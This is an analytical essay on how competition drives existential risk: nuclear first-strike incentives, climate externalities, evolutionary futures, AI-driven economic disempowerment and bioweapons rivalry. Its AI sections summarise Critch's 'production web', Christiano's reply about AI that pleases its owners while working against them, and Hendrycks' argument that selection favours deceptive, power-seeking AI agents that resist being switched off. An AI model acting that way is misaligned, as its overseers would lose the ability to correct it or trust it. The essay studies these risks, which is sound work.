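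Schelling's method shows how large the effect could be. Suppose retaliation is certain, so striking first is worth −0.9, a simultaneous exchange −0.95 and being the victim −1, while peace is still worth 1. A state that waits loses only 0.05 if the other side attacks, whereas a state that strikes loses 1.9 if the other side would have held back. It should therefore strike only if it is more than 97 percent sure that an attack is coming. As Jervis put it, states that can survive a surprise attack "need not act at the first, and ambiguous, sign of menace".

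Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario reverses these conditions. He imagines that submarines are easy to track, that one nuclear explosion destroys other nuclear weapons over a much wider area, and that missile launches are very hard to detect. Neither side could then protect its weapons or launch them before the enemy's arrived. If this raised the value of a surprise attack from 0.5 to 0.9 in Schelling's example, the chance of attack that a state could tolerate would fall from 50 to 10 percent. If the value rose above 1, each side would attack even if it felt perfectly safe, and the trust game would become a prisoner's dilemma. The superpowers in his scenario are no more hostile than the real ones were, and only the physics and engineering are different.

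### What rivalry explains about nuclear weapons

Secure forces reduced the incentive to attack, but the world's arsenals kept growing until 1986, when they reached about 70,300 warheads (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, 2025). The security dilemma explains part of this growth. Bostrom points out that a large force of missiles in hardened silos may guarantee one side's ability to retaliate, but it also threatens to destroy the other side's silos in a first strike.

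Some invented numbers show how this can drive up arsenals. Suppose each side wants 200 missiles to survive an attack, and each incoming warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target silo. If every missile carries one warhead, each side needs 1,000 missiles, because the other's 1,000 would destroy 800 of them. If every missile carries three warheads, an attacker can aim three at each silo, so only 0.8 percent of silos will survive and each side needs 25,000 missiles. If both sides put their missiles on undetectable submarines, each would need only 200.

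It is hard to believe that two superpowers with an enforceable agreement would have wanted anything like 70,000 warheads. Most of the reductions since the peak came in the 1990s, just after the Cold War ended, which also suggests that rivalry had kept the numbers high. Rivalry does not account for every warhead, however. The United States built most of its early long-range missiles after it learned that it was ahead, and Jervis notes that pressure from a military-industrial complex can make a government value weapons for their own sake.

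States keep nuclear weapons ready to launch because they fear a first strike. For a time the United States kept some of its nuclear bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Bostrom notes that this was very costly and raised the risk of an accidental or unauthorised attack.

Competition between nuclear powers makes failures of warning systems dangerous, though it does not explain why the systems fail. In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as American missile launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alert was a false alarm. Sensors would still fail in a world without hostile missiles, but nobody would have to decide within minutes whether to retaliate.

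### Warheads and treaties in 2026

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. Armed forces had deployed 4,012 with missiles and aircraft, and kept between 2,100 and 2,200 on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute expects the total to start rising in the coming years (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

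China's arsenal grew from about 600 to 620 warheads during 2025, and Kristensen and Korda think China may now keep up to 34 with its operational forces. To them, this and the early-warning system China is developing look like an effort to strengthen its ability to retaliate, but to a rival they can look like preparation for a first strike. President Trump said in November that China was "going hot and heavy on building nuclear weapons".

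No treaty has limited the American and Russian long-range arsenals since the last one, New START, expired in February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep to its main limits while the two countries worked out a new agreement, and the American government called for a new era of arms control that would include China. The treaty's end also removed a source of official figures on deployed weapons, so rivals may have to guess more.

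On 19 November 2026, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals. The same countries, with Britain and France, have held formal nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results. Trump said that China had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" for him to do. If his account is accurate, both governments see the benefit of a limit but disagree about who should give up what.

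### Harm from many small contributions

No single actor can wreck the climate, and the damage can happen even if no actor fears another. Suppose 100 actors can each do something that gains them 1 and causes damage of 3, which all 100 share equally. Each actor's own share of the damage it causes is only 0.03, so it gains a net 0.97 by acting, whatever the others do. But if all 100 act, each gains 1 and suffers 100 × 0.03 = 3 in damage, leaving it 2 worse off than if none had acted.

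A partial agreement can leave its members barely better off. If 34 actors agree to stop, the other 66 still cause damage of 1.98 to each actor. The members end up at −1.98, compared with −2 without an agreement, while the outsiders get −0.98. With only 33 members, the members would be worse off than without an agreement. Any of the 34 who broke the agreement would rise from −1.98 to −1.01, so each would rather let the others stop.

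Greenhouse gases follow this pattern. They come from industry, transport, farming and electricity generation all over the world, and each country's emissions warm all the others. Real countries are not equal, and a large one bears more of the damage it causes. But in the example, an actor would have to bear more than a third of everyone's losses before it stopped out of self-interest.

Much of the damage from warming will also fall on people not yet born. Suppose future generations bear 2.1 of the 3 units of damage in the example, leaving 0.9 for the 100 actors alive today. Together, those actors would gain 1 from each act and lose only 0.9, so they would carry on even if they could coordinate perfectly. Competition among the living would then not be the cause of the damage. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the idea of giving future generations a stronger political voice.

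Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario shows how much the outcome depends on facts that nobody chose. Forecasts from the 2010s typically put warming by 2100 at 3 to 4.5°C if countries made no significant effort to cut emissions, and forecasts based on current policies are now lower. Bostrom notes that if the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, the same behaviour might have led to 15 or 20°C of warming. He also imagines cheaper and more abundant fossil fuels, more expensive clean energy, and a long period with little visible harm before temperatures shot up.

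Cheaper clean energy reduces the private gain from polluting. If the gain in the example fell from 1 to below 0.03, all 100 actors would stop polluting without any agreement. Solar and wind power have become much cheaper, which has already removed the advantage of fossil fuels in some uses. This makes climate change easier to solve than a problem in which the harmful choice stays profitable.

### Whether either could be existential

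Both dangers could kill enormous numbers of people without being existential. A catastrophe causes extinction only if it reaches everyone or prevents the survivors from ever recovering. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider this difficult because people live all over the planet, and some go months without outside contact or have several years of stored food.

The most plausible route from nuclear war to existential catastrophe is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. The climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could die of famine after a war between the United States and Russia, which would still leave billions alive. Others doubt that so much soot would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a smaller war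 between India and Pakistan and found little lasting effect on the climate, though critics replied that Reisner's team had assumed too little fuel for the fires. If nuclear winter is real, no large first strike is safe, because the attacker's people would starve too. But Bostrom notes that Cold War planners largely ignored the possibility, so it could not have restrained them.

Forecasters think nuclear weapons are far less likely to cause extinction than mass death. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 0.55 percent chance that they would cause extinction. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 4 percent and 0.074 percent. The two groups differed by a factor of two on mass death and by a factor of more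 than seven on extinction, where there is no past case to learn from. In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that nuclear war and climate change each had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century.

These numbers are informed guesses, and a low one does not prove that we are safe. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers had neglected the effects of warming above 3°C and how it could combine with war, famine and disease. Even if warming could not cause extinction by itself, it might weaken humanity's ability to survive another disaster.

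The case that competition causes existential risk is stronger for nuclear war than for climate change, because rivalry built the arsenals that would make such a war so destructive. Competition also explains why countries emit more than is good for them all, but the warming most people expect is probably not existential. It would be only if the climate were much more sensitive to emissions than expected. An extreme outcome would therefore be partly bad luck, though countries that know this could happen and keep emitting are also choosing to take the risk.

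## How competition can shape the long-term future without a single disaster

Humanity could avoid nuclear war, stabilise the climate and still end up with a future that hardly anyone wanted. Actors gain ground by giving up whatever does not help them compete, and their rivals copy them or shrink. Over a long enough time, this selection could remove much of what people value without anyone deciding to remove it.

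In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2025), Guive Assadi of the Centre for the Governance of AI defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi judges this by what the most powerful actors would have chosen before the competition began. A compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied does not count, nor does competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as an election. Assadi sets aside extinction in the near future and asks what uncontrolled competition would do to a humanity that survives.

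### How small advantages add up

Suppose a hundred communities start out equally rich. Ninety-nine of them spend part of their income on music, leisure and care for the old, and grow by 2 percent a year. The hundredth spends nothing on these things and grows by 3 percent. It will own half of all wealth after about 470 years and more than 99 percent after 1,000. The other communities become about 11,000 times richer in the first 470 years, but a growing part of the world's resources serves purposes they do not share.

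Bostrom distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted. One kind of actor may take another's resources until the other dies out, or it may only leave the other with a shrinking share of the total. If they are competing for a fixed amount of land, a shrinking share is also an absolute loss. Bostrom counts even a shrinking share as a disaster, because the resources could have gone to something better.

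The slower communities could keep their share by giving up music and leisure themselves, but then those things would disappear even sooner. Assadi describes two ways such a change could become permanent. If technology stops advancing, the practices most competitive at that point may stay dominant for good. Competition may also change what people want, so anyone who later gains the power to choose will choose differently.

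### The spread of farming

Assadi's main historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support larger populations and tended to win fights over land with hunter-gatherers. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi objects that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it and no Stone Age society could have organised a worldwide refusal to farm.

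### Three things that could prevent an evolutionary future

A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants to spread. No state has ever ruled the whole world, but Assadi thinks one might do so through gradual agreement or conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent. A similar burst of growth in a country that already had 15 percent might give it 95 percent and the power to conquer the rest of the world. The government would also have to last, because even a million years is only a tiny part of the time that Earth can still support life.

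Strong coordination between independent actors could do the same. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by limiting licences and drawing lots for numbered fishing spots. Each boat then moved to the next spot each day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Great powers find this harder because they hide their strengths from each other and cannot bind themselves to keep a promise. Assadi suggests that reliable lie detectors might one day help, as might deposits that a country loses if it breaks a treaty.

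Technology can also help cheats. A 2015 programming contest challenged people to write nuclear warhead-inspection software that looked correct but was secretly designed to help a country cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

*Can Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog, argues that a good deal of coordination already exists. It describes a shared culture among the world's elites, who discuss policies and then adopt similar ones without any world government. But such agreement is weakest in the cases that matter here, where a country would gain most by departing from it.

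The last possibility is that defence becomes so much easier than attack that a society can ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will similarly put groups of galaxies out of each other's reach.

### A lower bound on the probability

Assadi turns these conditions into a calculation but leaves readers to supply their own estimates. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that no lasting world government will form, a 50 percent chance that strong coordination will also be missing if none does, and a 50 percent chance that defence will have no strong advantage if both are missing. The chance that all three are missing is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15 percent.

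The 15 percent figure is a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future only if such a future is certain when all three are missing. Assadi finds it hard to see what else could prevent one, which is a good reason to take the possibility seriously but doesn't prove that nothing else could. If competition had only a 60 percent chance of leading to an unwanted future in that case, the figure would fall to 9 percent. The true probability could also be above 15 percent, because a world government might not use its power to control competition, or might not know enough about the long-term effects of its choices.

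The calculation also assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems. If there is a 20 percent chance that it does not, the 15 percent becomes 12 percent. Still, dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence. Someone who was 80 percent sure at each of the three steps that the condition would be met would get 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent.

### A rich society with nobody in it

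Bostrom's 2004 essay on human evolution describes how far such a process might go. In its scenario, people can "upload" themselves by scanning their brains in detail and running them as software. An upload that needs to do its accounts can hire a specialised arithmetic program, and later it can hire other programs to speak for it and make its decisions. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves enjoy it, but they are less efficient and fall behind those that don't.

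Eventually there may be no complete minds left, only programs trading services with each other. If none of them is conscious, the society could be very rich but contain nobody who benefits. In a milder version, the workers are conscious but do only dull, repetitive labour, because love, humour and play no longer help anyone compete.

Art and play can advertise ability, much as a peacock's tail advertises its health, but Bostrom doubts that this would be enough for them to survive. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which software would not need to do, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would need fewer resources to judge its abilities than the mind would need to display them through art.

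People who valued conscious life could also spend their own money preserving it. But more productive rivals might rob them, and their values might change over time. The survival of conscious life is also a public good, so each person would be tempted to leave the cost to others.

Bostrom does not predict that any of this will happen, and he sees no strong reason to assume that minds like ours would or would not be inefficient in a world of uploads. But the scenarios undermine the assumption that evolution will keep producing things worth having just because it has done so before.

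### Colonists who cannot afford to stop

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) applied selection to space settlement. In the model, ships land in star systems, build colonies and send out more ships. Colonists want different things and act independently. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty system, so it belongs to whoever arrives first.

At the frontier, each colony launches many ships, but on average only one of them founds a new colony. If more than one succeeded, some colonists could use the surplus to travel slightly faster and still keep up their numbers. They would pull ahead and become the new frontier, and others could then overtake them in the same way until no surplus was left. The colonists at the front would be those who valued whatever kept them there.

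Hanson compares the result to a wildfire, which burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Anything that takes too long to exploit stays unused, because colonists who stop for it fall behind. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) emphasises that the colonists' behaviour depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period.

Values may also slow colonists less than the model suggests. In 2012 Carl Shulman, a co-author of the 2013 race model, made the earliest argument of this kind that Assadi knows of. Colonists who want to fill the universe with happy lives can race as hard as everyone else and start creating those lives only when there is nowhere left to colonize. Until then, their ships need to carry only some extra instructions. If the instructions slowed the ships by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling 10 billion light years.

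Even that handicap would be fatal over an infinite distance, but the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go. The argument only works if colonists keep their original goals for billions of years, and it does not apply to anyone whose values have to be satisfied along the way.

### Automated companies that leave people behind

Selection could take effect much sooner in an economy run by AI. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario called the "production web". Companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated mining, construction and manufacturing companies trade mainly with each other until they no longer need human workers or suppliers.

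At first people receive many cheap goods, so regulators struggle to show that anyone has been harmed. Countries with strict rules loosen them or lose business to countries without such rules. By the time people understand that the companies' activities threaten human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines do not.

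Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the same because the pressure to produce more does not depend on who takes which step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to stop one member. Making one company's AI safe might likewise achieve little if its competitors carried on.

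The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that the story does not explain why the companies' owners get nothing. A company whose AI served its shareholders could automate everything, compete as hard as any other company and still give them the proceeds. If food and oxygen became scarce, the AI would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. Christiano therefore attributes the disaster to AI systems that do not do what their owners want, a failure that could happen without any competition.

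Critch answered that serving an owner is a matter of degree. A board might first hold regular meetings with its automated chief executive to correct its course. When the meetings made the company slower than its rivals, the board would cut them back, while wishing that all the other boards would stop cutting theirs. The AI would be following its instructions, but each instruction would give the owners less of what they wanted. Christiano thought that an AI that kept the board happy from day to day while leading it towards death would plainly be working against its owners.

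They also disagreed about how much it costs to look after people. Suppose most companies reinvest 99 percent of their income, while one group reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that this group's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share of income reinvested, the group would lose only about 31 percent of its share, but a group that had to spend half its income on human needs would lose about 99 percent.

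Critch accepted that respecting human values would be only a tiny disadvantage in the long run, but thought that ignoring them could bring a larger advantage early on. One country might allow slightly more automation than another, and the other would then copy it. No single step would be large enough to make their leaders meet. In 2021 Critch put the chance of such a race ending in human extinction this century at 10 percent or more, compared with about 3 percent at most for a takeover by a single power.

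Shulman thought governments would step in. By his figures, the United States, its allies and China accounted for about 40 percent of the world economy and a larger share of its AI industry. He thought that if their AI advisers honestly warned them that they were about to die, this small group of governments could make a bargain and would have the power to enforce it. This is a good answer as long as the warning is clear and comes while governments still have control. Critch's story is most plausible when the danger looks like prosperity until late. His story requires both a failure to coordinate and AI that serves its owners imperfectly, so solving either problem well enough could prevent the disaster.

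### Selection among AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition will also influence what AI systems are like. Natural selection can act on them if companies adapt them to different tasks, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever works.

Suppose that one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can occasionally profit by breaking the law. It therefore tends to do better, and other companies adopt agents like it. Hendrycks expects the same pressure to favour deception, the pursuit of power and resistance to being switched off. This selection could happen very quickly, because AI systems that design their own successors might produce several generations in minutes, while a human generation takes decades.

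The argument is weaker while people decide which systems to copy. A company will drop an agent that lies to it, and a large enough fine makes an honest agent more profitable than a dishonest one. Hendrycks proposes regulation, along with limits on what agents can do and institutions that reward cooperation. People have bred dogs for thousands of years without losing control of them, but breeders can see which dogs bite. Hendrycks worries that selection will favour agents whose misconduct is hard to detect.

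Software also does not have to mutate, because programs can check copies against the original. Assadi suggests that AI systems whose goals had drifted could be reset to an earlier state. A civilisation that gave its AI systems stable goals might therefore avoid an evolutionary future altogether. Bostrom is less confident, because new and unwanted traits can also appear when minds learn, acquire new abilities or combine.

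### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose influence even if AI improved slowly and no AI system tried to seize power. According to the paper, economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. A less obvious reason is that companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending.

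If AI could do most work more cheaply than people, companies and governments would need people much less. Companies that kept people in charge would lose to competitors that did not, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. The companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for voters to protect themselves.

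Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, the economy might grow tenfold while people's share of spending fell from 100 to 20 percent. People would be twice as rich but would direct only a fifth of economic activity. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford to live. They regard even the relative case as an enormous loss of potential, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent disempowerment.

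No state has ever been able to do without people, but some oil-rich states rely little on taxing their citizens. Several have never become democracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the economic need for them, at least while people still do the work of government.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a simple version of the absolute case, in which AI takes people's jobs, leaving them unable to afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come after the technology exists, from managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs. Generous public payments would let people who lost their jobs still afford to live, but they would need enough political power to keep the payments in place.

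The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption is questionable, because mass unemployment could cause unrest or a political backlash long before people had lost the power to act on it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing influence against such resistance, so the outcome may depend on whether voters notice the danger while their votes still matter.

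Competition would not be the only cause. People may choose an AI companion over a human one, or let an AI make decisions to save themselves trouble, even when they face no competition. By the coordination test, competition is responsible for the part of the outcome that people would have stopped if they could have agreed to stop together.

### Whether selection is strong, and whether its results are bad

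Selection seems weak for now. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks makes them less competitive, and old constitutions and religions survive without any obvious economic advantage. People who live far above subsistence can keep unprofitable customs. Technology also changes so quickly that a practice may stop being useful before it spreads. In the example of the hundred communities, the fastest-growing one took 470 years to own half the world, while the industrial revolution began less than 300 years ago.

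Assadi doubts that these conditions will last. A fixed stock of resources probably cannot support endless growth in wealth, and a growing population could eventually bring incomes back down to subsistence. Bostrom notes that this could happen almost at once among uploads, since they could copy themselves far faster than any economy can grow. If technology stops changing, even slight advantages will have time to spread. If the fastest community had grown only 0.1 percentage points faster than the others, it would have taken about 4,700 years to own half the world, which is short for a civilisation that may last millions of years.

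A future that nobody chose could still be good, so an evolutionary future is not automatically an existential risk. Natural selection produced humans, who are capable of love and curiosity. Farming made early farmers ill, but it eventually made modern medicine possible. Most Europeans in 1500 would probably not have chosen the religious freedom their descendants enjoy.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe coined the term "value erosion" for an existential catastrophe in which competition permanently and drastically reduces what humanity can achieve. A world full of fairly happy people could meet this description if a far better one had been possible. Assadi finds value erosion plausible, since there is no reason to expect the traits that spread best to be the most valuable, but leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be. Assadi also suspects that value erosion is harder to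 prevent than more sudden dangers, because the more competition determines the course of history, the less difference present efforts are likely to make.

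## Engineered pandemics

An engineered pandemic could start with a germ that a government built as a weapon, that a research laboratory lost control of, or that a small group released to kill as many people as possible. Rivalry is an obvious motive for a government and a weaker one for a scientist. It hardly applies to such a group, though the companies that sell the tools needed to engineer germs also compete.

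### The Soviet weapons programme

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up offensive biological weapons. Britain, which had already abandoned its own, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The British draft provided for inspections and banned research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to Leitenberg (2014) in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a few months after the Soviet leadership had secretly approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme.

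That programme became the largest in history. It had 40 to 50 facilities, and its spare factories could have produced thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if war had seemed near. Western governments knew little about it until the director of a major institute defected to Britain in 1989.

One possible explanation is that Soviet leaders thought the Americans were cheating. American agencies had encouraged this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the army fed Soviet intelligence false information about weapons research, and after Nixon's announcement a double agent told the Soviets that a secret American programme was continuing. The operation ended in mid-1971, soon after the White House learned of it.

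Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who published a long history of the Soviet programme in 2012, were unsure how much the deception mattered. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of their book, the deception may have reinforced a belief that Soviet officials already held. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes their suggestion that it led to a huge expansion of anthrax production. Leitenberg has since concluded from interviews with former officials that it did not influence the decision to break the treaty. Communist Party papers from 1986 to 1992 do not mention the deception, but they date from at least fifteen years after that decision.

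Whatever its source, the belief was useful to people who wanted the programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes briefings at which the KGB told weapons scientists that the Americans were still developing biological weapons. The KGB's most senior officers almost certainly knew this was false. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for weapons they already wanted.

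Fear of the United States also cannot explain why the programme began in 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had one. By 1970, after fighting on the border with China, Soviet planners were worried about that country as well. Some of the pressure came from scientists. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic research, in which the Soviet Union had fallen far behind, and reportedly said that officials would never pay for ten new medicines: "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine, but nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the programme's most influential advocate. Ovchinnikov was also competing, but for funds within the Soviet Union, and a treaty between states could not have changed that.

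The programme continued after the Cold War. American and British leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev to close it as many as fifteen times in 1990 and 1991. Boris Yeltsin promised in 1992 to dismiss the officers who ran it, but they kept their posts.

### A treaty without inspections

The United States gave up its biological weapons before there was a treaty, partly because its officials saw little military use for them. Zilinskas thinks Soviet planners, by contrast, expected an advantage from weapons that no rival knew about or could prepare for. A government that thinks this way is in a prisoner's dilemma, and proof that its rival has disarmed makes cheating more attractive. Access to American laboratories might have been enough to stop the Soviet programme if the motive was fear, but if it was advantage, only inspections inside the Soviet Union could have done so.

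Even access to a site may not calm a suspicious government. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons site that was becoming a cancer laboratory, and complained that the visit was superficial. Finding a building empty also doesn't rule out that the work has moved elsewhere.

Even imperfect inspections can deter a government from running a secret weapons programme. Suppose the programme is worth 2 units to the government while it stays secret, and exposure would leave the government 10 units worse off than having no programme. The government then gains on average from cheating only if the chance of exposure is below one in six. Under the Biological Weapons Convention that chance was very small, so any government that could keep a secret still had an incentive to cheat.

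Verification is hard partly because vaccine makers and weapons makers can use much of the same equipment. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats. Russia agreed in 1992 to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors, but talks on how to conduct the visits collapsed in 1996. Russia now denies that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive programme, and according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, Western officials still have doubts about Russia's compliance.

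A government has good reason not to release a germ that could spread to its own people. Zilinskas thinks Soviet planners would have avoided contagious diseases in a war with China, because an epidemic could have spread to neighbouring countries. An accidental release may be the greater danger. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Anthrax very rarely passes from one person to another, but the Soviet weapons programme also worked on diseases that do.

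### Research on dangerous pathogens

Scientists who publish a discovery first get most of the credit, and famous results help them raise money. In 2011 two rival teams, one in the Netherlands and one working in the United States and Japan, reported that they had made a deadly bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. Both defended the work as a way to recognise dangerous strains in nature. If they believed this, each team would probably have done its experiment even without a rival. But rivalry still added to the danger, because two laboratories rather than one took a risk to answer much the same question.

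Even a laboratory with no rivals may take too much risk, since it keeps the credit for a discovery while an escaped virus threatens everyone. Accidents happen "with some regularity" even in laboratories with the strictest safeguards, according to *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). In 1937 a Soviet scientist developing a plague vaccine travelled to Moscow without knowing he was infected. He and two other people died, and only a quick response by the health authorities prevented an epidemic. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing, infected several people and killed one.

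Experts disagree enormously about how likely such an accident is to start a pandemic. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby estimated that a year of work on enhanced flu viruses in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of causing one. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, calculated that it would happen less than once in 33 billion years. A scientist who believes Fouchier's figure will go ahead with or without a competitor, so a resulting disaster would count as bad luck under the coordination test.

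The US government stopped funding some of this research from 2014 to 2017, and in July 2026 the White House issued a broader policy. According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health, Jay Bhattacharya, described some research as too risky to pursue at all and said that researchers, institutions and funders would be accountable for reporting risks. Such a policy can stop American laboratories from competing by being careless, but it has little influence over foreign laboratories that don't receive American funding.

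### Why scientists held back from mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its DNA from only one form and its proteins from only one form. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, expects that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

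In December 2024 Adamala and colleagues, a group of 38 scientists, warned that immune systems might fail to stop mirror bacteria. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, and urged that nobody create the bacteria. Creating them had been a long-term goal for some of the group. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the US National Science Foundation had awarded nearly $4 million in 2019 for work towards mirror cells.

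Restraint was easier because scientists had little to gain from making mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues argued that mirror molecules may make useful drugs, but that manufacturers can produce them without mirror bacteria. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave countries a strategic advantage and were already in use when experts raised the alarm. A scientist who accepts the warning about mirror bacteria has almost nothing to gain by racing to make them and would share in the harm, so holding back is the best choice even if someone else continues.

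No research group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism now, according to BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*. In a brief published by the United Nations University, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Governments have done less. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

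Restraint will be harder to maintain over the steps towards a mirror bacterium, because some are useful. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image copy of the structure that cells use to build proteins, could make mirror drugs easier to manufacture. Some scientists consider it a red line, according to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), but others want to build one. Companies and laboratories could compete over such steps even if they all opposed creating a mirror bacterium.

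Some scientists also doubt the danger of mirror cells. The biochemist David Perrin told BBC Science Focus that the evidence of immune evasion is not strong, and that several common antibiotics should work on the cells. A single laboratory that shared this view could break a voluntary agreement, even if it had no wish to beat a rival.

Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, fear that governments could start a race where none exists. If the United States worked only with its allies, other countries might suspect a secret programme and begin their own. The paper advises the United States to work with China from the start, and to promise never to build mirror life even if it suspects that others are doing so.

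### Companies that sell DNA

Laboratories can order custom-made DNA online. A careful supplier checks whether the order matches anything dangerous and whether the customer is legitimate. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this practice to voluntary steps by private companies and organisations after 2002. Several suppliers formed a screening consortium in 2009, and the US government issued voluntary guidance a year later. Edward You, who represented the FBI in that work, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that officials learned far more about judging orders than about judging customers' intentions.

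Screening DNA orders costs money and can delay them. Suppose two suppliers, A and B, each fill 100 orders and earn 10 on each, and screening costs 1 per order. If only one screens, 20 of its customers move to the other. Suppose also that each supplier that does not screen costs A and B 150 each on average, because an attack with mail-order DNA would damage the whole industry.

| | B screens | B does not screen |
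|---|---|---|
| **A screens** | 900, 900 | 570, 1,050 |
| **A does not screen** | 1,050, 570 | 700, 700 |

Each company does better by not screening, whatever the other does, so neither screens and each earns 700 instead of the 900 it would earn if both did. A law that made both screen would raise their profits. A company that already screens while its rival doesn't would gain even more, going from 570 to 900. But if the companies expected no damage from an attack, two that didn't screen would earn 1,000 each and have no reason to want the law, even if the public needed it.

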